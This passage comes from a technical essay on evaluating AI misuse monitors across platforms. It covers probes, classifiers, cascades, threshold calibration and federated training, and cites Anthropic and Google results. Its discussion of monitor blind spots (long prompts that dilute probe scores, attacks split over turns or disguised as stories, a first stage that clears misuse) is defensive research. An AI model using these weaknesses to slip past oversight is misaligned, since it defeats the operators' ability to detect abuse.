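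A fairer comparison uses SWE-chat, a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 benign sessions, or 0.56%. This is much better than 5%, but if one session in 1,000 were misuse, there would still be about six false alarms for every true one. Alfano and colleagues also tried a stricter setting, which allowed false alarms on at most 1% of the difficult validation sessions. The probe then flagged only three SWE-chat sessions, about 0.09%, but the share of harmful chunks it caught fell from 93.1% to 65.0%, and the share of harmful sessions fell from 94.1% to 80.2%. A large platform would probably need something like the stricter setting, so the lower detection rates are the ones to compare with the false-alarm rates that companies accept in production.

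### Does the alarm come in time?

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 synthetic sessions and reports the share of attacks a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of benign sessions. Unlike F1, this measure doesn't depend on the base rate. A company can also set such a limit on false alarms in practice, because it needs only a collection of benign sessions to find the right threshold. Some monitors have no usable threshold. Even at its strictest setting, one flagged 63% of benign sessions, because it had given them all its highest possible suspicion score.

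The benchmark also scores timing. Let $t^*$ be the message at which a monitor first raises an alarm, and let $W$ be the harm window, the stretch from first harmful commitment to completed attack in which an alarm earns credit. The best monitor is the one that maximises

$$P(t^* \in W \mid \text{harmful session}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{any alarm} \mid \text{benign session}) \le 0.1$$

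An ordinary detection rate adds together alarms that come early, in time and late. The difference is large for attacks split into innocent-looking requests, as these results for monitors running on Google's open model Gemma 4 show:

| What the monitor does | Attacks caught | Caught within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole session and judges its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
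| Reads the whole session and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the best ordinary detection rate has the worst timing. Almost all the badly timed alarms were early. When Pramod and colleagues read 21 of them, they often found the agent preparing for harm it had not yet done, and only one alarm came before anything harmful had appeared. Many security teams would welcome an alarm at the preparation stage. Accepting alarms up to four messages early raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 points, so the scores depend a good deal on how early an alarm can come and still count. The scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same sessions they used for scoring. When they took the thresholds from separate sessions, the scores fell by about 12 points on average.

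Choosing the window involves a policy judgement. The Oxford benchmark treats harm as beginning when the agent commits to it, so an alarm on the user's request just before that is too early. Reflection AI labels the harmful request as misuse and wants an alarm there, even if the model goes on to refuse. A monitor that immediately flags every harmful request would therefore do well on Reflection AI's test and badly on the Oxford one. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the Oxford monitors that judge actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the sessions. The benchmark counts those flags as false alarms, but a company that wants to know who is asking for help with phishing would not.

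Reflection AI's own timing figures are easier to interpret because they separate early, on-time and late alarms from misses. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe first raised an alarm during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795. It missed the other 168. The 94.1% detection rate for sessions therefore includes the 28% of harmful sessions in which at least one harmful chunk passed before the first alarm.

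### Testing on logs that nobody can share

To avoid the privacy problem, Sommer and Paxson suggested that researchers send their analysis program to a network's owner, who would run it on the traffic and send back the results. An AI company could do the same with someone else's text classifier and return only the number of exchanges flagged at each threshold, but it could not do so with an activation probe trained on another company's model. The outside researchers also could not read the errors if they received only counts, so the company's staff would have to read them, preferably in a sample the researchers had specified.

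A company can also run a new monitor silently on its own live traffic, as Anthropic did for a month. The traffic is real, and false alarms don't affect users. But live traffic has no labels. Mahoney and Chan treated their university server's traffic as free of attacks, yet they found 33 suspicious web requests in a sample of traffic from the same department's main server. On an AI platform, staff can read the flagged exchanges to estimate precision, but the misuse that the monitor missed stays hidden among millions of exchanges. They could estimate the detection rate by planting known attacks from test accounts, although this covers only the kinds of attack they thought of.

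Outside evaluators can supply attacks that the developers did not think of. In 2026, Gray Swan helped test Reflection AI's probe with attacks aimed at 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Before monitoring, at least one attack succeeded for 77 of them, and the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of those. An average would conceal these weaknesses, which matter because an attacker needs only one method that works. The test was also easier for the probe than a real attack would be, because Gray Swan's program recorded its attempts against the model without the probe and could not adapt to it. A stronger test would let the evaluators attack the complete system and see when it blocks them, as a real user can.

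These tests fall furthest short on the operator's verdict. Alfano and colleagues did measure how much their probe slows the model, which operators care about. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. These slowdowns are small enough for a company to run the probe. To learn whether the alarms are useful, the company would have to give them to the staff who review accounts and record how often an alarm led them to something they would otherwise have missed. It would also have to ask the users whose work the monitor interrupted.

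## What can be repaired on the new platform

A company whose monitor performs badly on a new platform can adjust the threshold, retrain the monitor or put a more capable model behind it. Adjusting the threshold takes by far the least work, but it fully corrects for only some kinds of input shift and barely helps with others.

### Resetting the threshold

Suppose a monitor's scores for benign exchanges on the old platform follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, while its scores for misuse follow $N(4,1)$. A threshold of 3.29 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 76%. On the new platform, harmless users ask about more sensitive subjects, so benign scores follow $N(1,1)$. Misuse scores stay the same. The table assumes 10 million exchanges a day on each platform, with misuse in 1 of every 1,000:

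| | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old platform | 3.29 | 0.05% | 76% | 5,000 | 7,600 | 60% |
| New platform, old threshold | 3.29 | 1.1% | 76% | 110,000 | 7,600 | 6% |
| New platform, new threshold | 4.29 | 0.05% | 39% | 5,000 | 3,900 | 44% |

Raising the threshold to 4.29 brings false alarms back to 5,000 a day, but the monitor then misses 61% of misuse instead of 24%. The AUC reflects little of this loss, falling only from 0.998 to 0.983, because most benign exchanges still score far below most misuse.

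Resetting the threshold works much better if all the scores shift by the same amount. For example, people might write longer messages on the new platform, and longer messages might score higher whether or not they are harmful. If misuse scores then follow $N(5,1)$, a threshold of 4.29 restores both the 0.05% false-alarm rate and the 76% detection rate.

A company that looks only at benign traffic cannot distinguish these two cases. In both, false alarms rise to 1.1% and a threshold of 4.29 brings them back down, but the detection rate ends up at 39% in one and 76% in the other. Misuse scores can also fall to $N(3,1)$ while benign scores stay the same. The detection rate then drops to 39% at the old threshold, but the false-alarm rate does not change, so it cannot reveal the drop.

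### How much local data this takes

To measure a false-alarm rate $F$ to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, a company needs about this many benign exchanges:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \frac{1}{F}$$

For a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, $n$ is about 190,000 exchanges, of which about 96 would be false alarms. A platform with 10 million exchanges a day receives 190,000 in half an hour, but it should spread the sample over a week or more to include weekends and different time zones. A company with 5,000 exchanges a day would need more than five weeks to collect the sample.

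The sample can be ordinary traffic, as long as nearly all of it is benign. If misuse makes up 1 in 100,000 exchanges, the sample contains about two cases, which hardly affect the threshold. At 1 in 1,000, the effect is large. Suppose the company treats all the traffic in the example as benign and picks the threshold that flags 0.05% of it. More than half of the flagged exchanges are misuse, which raises the threshold to about 4.54 and lowers the detection rate to 30%. To avoid this, staff can read the few hundred highest-scoring exchanges, leaving the other 189,000 or so unread, and remove the misuse they find before setting the threshold.

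Measuring the detection rate takes far fewer examples, but they must all be examples of misuse. About 90 would be enough to measure a rate of 39% to within ten percentage points. On a platform where 1 in 100,000 exchanges is misuse, those 90 would be scattered among about nine million exchanges. The company can't use the monitor to find them, because the sample would leave out the misuse the monitor misses. User reports, investigations of banned accounts and planted attacks can supply some examples, but none gives a random sample of the platform's misuse.

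A new threshold also does not correct policy shift. If the new platform permits exploit code, requests for it still score as high as forbidden requests. A guard model that takes the platform's rules as input is a better remedy.

### Anthropic's thresholds on real traffic

Published results for Anthropic's classifiers show how much the false-alarm rate can vary at one fixed threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, one for the user's messages and one for the model's replies. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within several limits on false alarms, such as 5% on single questions from WildChat.

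With those thresholds, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. On 1,000 chemistry questions from real users in WildChat, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The same classifiers could therefore wrongly flag a much larger share of questions in an assistant for research chemists than in a study app for school pupils.

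The operators of the research chemists' platform could raise the threshold, but the classifier would then catch fewer attacks. A larger classifier may be a better repair. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness, the larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets of exam questions. They concluded that the smaller ones failed mainly because they weren't good enough at difficult chemistry.

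They also reduced false alarms in preliminary experiments. They took topics that an earlier version had blocked too often, added them to the constitution's list of permitted topics, generated new synthetic examples and retrained. A platform could do this with its own false alarms. It should check the result on real messages not used in the retraining, since Shire and Kim's added examples helped on prompts they had made themselves but hardly at all on other people's.

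WildChat was a fairly good substitute for Anthropic's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and these refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A third system, for which they applied the target only to the second stage, refused 0.036%. All three refused less than intended, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. That is close enough for a first guess on a general-purpose assistant, whose users probably resemble WildChat's, but it is not evidence that WildChat would suit a coding agent or a chemistry service.

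These refusal rates put a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. If a system refuses a share $q$ of all traffic, the refusals of benign exchanges can't exceed that share, so

$$F \le \frac{q}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. When misuse is rare, this means that $F$ is at most about $q$. The later system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so its false-alarm rate there was no higher than about 0.05%, which is a strong result for a classifier trained on synthetic data.

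We can infer little about precision from the ceiling. If misuse of the relevant kind made up 1 in 100,000 exchanges, true alarms could account for at most 0.001% of traffic, and at least 98% of the flags were wrong, but if it made up 1 in 2,000, every flag could have been right. The detection rate on production traffic is also unknown, so a fall in refusals from 0.073% to 0.038% could mean fewer false alarms or more missed misuse. Anthropic's paid attackers found about 19 serious weaknesses per million attempts in the system with the higher refusal rate and 9 per million in the other, so the drop probably didn't come from missing more misuse.

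Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the *increase* in refusals when the classifiers were added to a model that already refused some requests. It represents about 19 of 5,000 conversations, so with sampling error the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged in a month of traffic by a system that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

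### Training on several networks at once

If a detector fails on new networks because it learned the peculiarities of one, an obvious remedy is to train it on several. Magán-Carrión, Urda and colleagues tried this with three datasets in *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (2021). UGR'16 contains real traffic from a Spanish internet provider, UNSW-NB15 is a laboratory dataset, and NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of the 1999 KDD Cup data.

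The datasets had different features, so the researchers first converted them to a common form. For each batch of flows, they counted how often each kind of value occurred and divided by the batch size. Every batch became one row of numbers between 0 and 1, whichever network it came from.

Detectors trained on one dataset averaged 0.905 on that dataset and 0.533 on the others. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they are averages of its AUC results, so 0.533 is barely better than guessing. The next table shows what happened when the researchers trained on all three datasets. It gives the random forest's AUC, averaged over benign traffic, denial of service and port scanning, for the larger version of the data:

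| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on one other dataset | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGR'16 | 0.982 | 0.473 | 0.988 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.941 | 0.547 | 0.829 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.808 | 0.535 | 0.675 |

Combining the data recovered all of the loss on UGR'16, about 70% of it on UNSW-NB15 and half on NSL-KDD. Magán-Carrión and colleagues concluded that the combined detector generalises better. But all three test networks had contributed training data, so the experiment shows that one detector can work on three networks whose data it was trained on. It might not help on a fourth. Even for those three, there was little reason to prefer the combined detector, because one trained only on local data did clearly better on two of them and almost as well on the third.

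The combined detector may also have learned to recognise the datasets. On the smaller version of the data, the random forest's AUC for benign traffic was 0.983 within UGR'16, 0.892 within UNSW-NB15 and 0.676 within NSL-KDD, but it rose to 0.998 when all three were tested together. In the converted data, NSL-KDD consists mostly of denial-of-service attacks with almost no benign traffic, so a detector that recognises an NSL-KDD row can mark it as an attack on that basis alone. Pooling doesn't remove this kind of shortcut unless each source contains a reasonable mix of attacks and benign traffic. Fomin's misuse probes could have used the same kind of shortcut, and seven standard remedies barely improved their performance on new sources.

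### Sharing a detector without sharing traffic

Organisations rarely want to give each other their traffic. Federated learning lets them train together anyway. Each site trains a copy of the detector on its own data and sends the resulting weights to a server. The server averages them, usually giving more influence to sites with more data, and returns the average for another round. If site $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and arrives at weights $w_k$, the shared detector has weights

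$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

In *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks*, Bilal, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this on three datasets of traffic from connected devices. Detectors had a macro-F1 of up to 98% on the dataset they were trained on and lost up to 30 points on one they had not seen. Training on all three datasets gave a macro-F1 of about 90% across them. This is encouraging for sites that all join the training, but this study, too, did not leave a dataset out of the combined training to represent a new site.

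Two other federated studies test something narrower than a move to a new network. Azad (2026), in *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection*, combined shared training with local adjustment for each participant. On other participants' data, the resulting detectors reached an F1 of 0.929, compared with 0.914 for detectors that each participant trained alone. All the participants held portions of one dataset, CICIDS2017, so they differed in their mix of attacks but not in their network. *Adaptive and Proximal Federated Optimization for Transferable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used the same dataset to study transfer from one class of attack to another. An earlier paper, *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025), does report transfer between datasets, using two extra data-preparation steps before training.

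AI companies could use federated learning to train a shared text classifier without exchanging customers' conversations. They would first have to agree on a common set of labels, much as Bilal and colleagues merged each dataset's attack types into common families. Otherwise, companies with different rules would send the server conflicting weights, and the averaged classifier might not work well for any of them. Activation probes could be trained this way only if the companies ran the same model.

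### Adding labelled examples from the new site

A site that can label some of its own attacks has a more direct option. Hakim and colleagues gave their four industrial-network detectors increasing amounts of labelled traffic from Gotham, one of the networks on which they had failed:

| Model | F1 with no local data | With 2,961 local examples | With 14,805 local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | no improvement | 0.638 |
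| LSTM (a network that reads its inputs in sequence) | about 0.28 | 0.585 | 0.429 |
| Simple neural network | 0.264 | little change | 0.289 |
| Convolutional network | about 0.19 | no improvement | no improvement |

Even the best result is far below the 0.97 that all four models scored on their original network. The comparison between models isn't entirely fair, because Hakim and colleagues retrained the decision tree on its old data plus the new examples but adjusted the neural networks on the new examples alone. This difference in training can't explain why the LSTM got worse with more data, or why the convolutional network never improved despite being adjusted the same way as the LSTM.

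Labeling is also slow. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a limit of 80 malware samples a day for a company, and at that rate 14,805 labels would take about six months. Network flows may be quicker to label than malware, but a company should still label a few hundred first and check on separate local data that the detector is improving.

### How Google changed its Gemini probes

Developers may also know in advance how the new data will differ. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to spot requests for cyberattacks in the prompts that Gemini 2.5 Flash receives. Nearly all their training prompts were short, but some Gemini users paste in whole collections of code. The researchers therefore built test prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens by placing a harmful request before, after or between large bodies of code.

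Their simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. It averages a score over every token, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and harmless tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5. In one of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, which is too close to the −1 of a harmless prompt for any threshold to separate the two reliably.

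An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight before it averages them, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks when trained on short prompts. The researchers repaired this in two ways. One was to train it on long prompts as well. The other was a new design, the rolling attention probe, which calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. The table compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash working from written instructions:

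| | Simple average | Attention | Attention, long training | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatically disguised attacks | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
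| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

Both repairs solved most of the problem with long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory and have to be moved in and out during training. The new design did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

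Neither repair did as much for the other shifts. The training data already contained attacks spread over several turns, yet the rolling attention probe still missed 26% of them, about three times its miss rate on short prompts. It also missed 42% of the attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as part of a story. These were new to it, but so were the known jailbreaks, of which it missed only 2.4%. A company therefore can't assume that a probe repaired for one kind of new input will cope with the next. (The last row is imprecise, since its percentages are all multiples of 1/61 and apparently come from just 61 conversations.)

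Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they have more chances to produce a high score by accident. A prompt of 200 tokens contains 20 separate runs of ten, while one of 900,000 contains 90,000. If the runs were independent, keeping false alarms at 1% of prompts would allow an accidental high score in 1 run in 2,000 for the short prompt, but only 1 in 9 million for the long one. Another design that Kramár and colleagues tried used the highest single-token score. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

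### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the probes on disguised attacks and long conversations, so it is tempting to have a model like that read everything. The cost is the obstacle. A two-stage cascade avoids most of it, because only a share $e$ of the traffic reaches the larger model. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange and the second $c_2$, the average cost is

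$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The compute savings at Anthropic follow from this formula. In Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier's compute is 1, the system used about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, which cut the total to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

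The first stage can use a low threshold, because passing on a harmless exchange takes some computing but doesn't interrupt anyone. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold low enough to pass on the vast majority of their own testers' attacks. This doesn't seem to have reduced security much. Paid attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts against the two-stage system and two in 226,000 against a single large classifier. The rates are almost the same, though such small counts can't rule out a moderate difference. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

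The two stages also work better if they make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked attempted jailbreaks by score, their probe's ranking matched the large classifier's less closely than the small classifier's did. Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's caught more attacks than either did alone. A new platform with a different model can't use Anthropic's probe, but it could train its own. The researchers trained theirs on a text classifier's scores and found that this worked about as well as using the original labels. A company that already has a text classifier could therefore run it over a large set of example exchanges and train a probe on its own model to reproduce the scores, although the probe would probably repeat some of the classifier's mistakes.

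Moving to a new platform harms the first stage less than it harms a single monitor. With the scores from the start of this section, a first stage that passes on everything above 1.6 sends the second stage 5.5% of benign exchanges and 99.2% of misuse on the old platform. On the new one, it sends 27% of benign exchanges, so the second stage costs five times as much to run. Raising the threshold to 2.6 brings this back to 5.5%, and the first stage still passes on 92% of misuse. A single monitor with a 0.05% false-alarm rate on the new platform would catch 39%.

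The second stage then has the harder job. To keep false alarms at 0.05% of all benign traffic, it can flag only about 0.9% of the benign exchanges it receives, all of which already looked suspicious to the probe. It also can't recover anything that the first stage clears. If the first stage passes on a share $d_1$ of misuse and the second catches a share $d_2$ of what it receives, the whole system catches

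$$D = d_1 d_2 \le d_1$$

If a new kind of misuse scores no higher than ordinary traffic on the new platform, the probe forwards only 5.5% of it to the second stage, so the system would miss 94.5% even if the second stage were perfect. This could easily happen with the long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' test, if the simple averaging probe were placed before Gemini, or with the injected instructions that Biswas found to score close to zero.

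Google's version can also produce false alarms. Its probe flags the highest-scoring prompts without consulting the larger model, so if benign prompts score higher on a new platform, some will cross the upper threshold and be flagged with no later check. Anthropic's system sends those exchanges to the second stage, where a low score from the large classifier can outweigh the probe's high score.

A company can look for misuse that the probe misses by sending the larger model a small random sample of the exchanges the probe cleared. In the example with 10 million exchanges a day and misuse in 1 of every 1,000, the probe clears about 800 harmful exchanges a day. Sampling 1% of cleared traffic would send the larger model about eight of them a day and raise its workload by about 17%. If misuse were 1 in 100,000, the same sampling rate would catch a harmful exchange in the sample only about once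 every twelve days.
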